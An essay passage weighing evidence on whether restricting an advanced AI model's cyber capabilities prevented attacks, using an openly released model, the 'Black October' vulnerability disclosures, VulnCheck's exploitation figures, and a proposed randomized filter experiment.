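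GLM-5.3 provides a rough natural experiment because it made abilities like those of Mythos Preview publicly available with weak safeguards. If protecting Mythos Preview had been preventing many attacks, attacks might have risen once attackers had a substitute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) recalls writing that there was little public sign of change more than a month after the weights were released. Lambert had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April.

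A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, along with more reports of hacking, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but was less sure that "fine" was the right word, and acknowledged not being a cybersecurity expert. The disclosures are weak evidence in either direction, because a defender with a good model can find and announce a flaw that no attacker has used. Public reports also don't show how many of the October attacks involved GLM-5.3.

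Few attacks in September would also be hard to interpret. This could mean that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as Anthropic feared, or that five months of repairs had removed many of the easiest targets. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic is ambiguous for the same reason. VulnCheck takes it as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful early repairs would also keep the number low.

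Even a large study could miss an effect as small as the one in the illustrative estimate. If attackers who use AI carried out half of all attacks, an 11% fall in their activity would reduce the total by about 5%. During 2026, models became more capable, developers changed their filters, and companies installed more patches. Any of these changes could have moved the total by that much.

A developer could get a clearer answer by applying a stricter filter to randomly chosen accounts and comparing what happened with the other accounts. But it would have to leave those other accounts with a filter it believed was weaker, and it would still need to find out what blocked users did next on systems it couldn't see.
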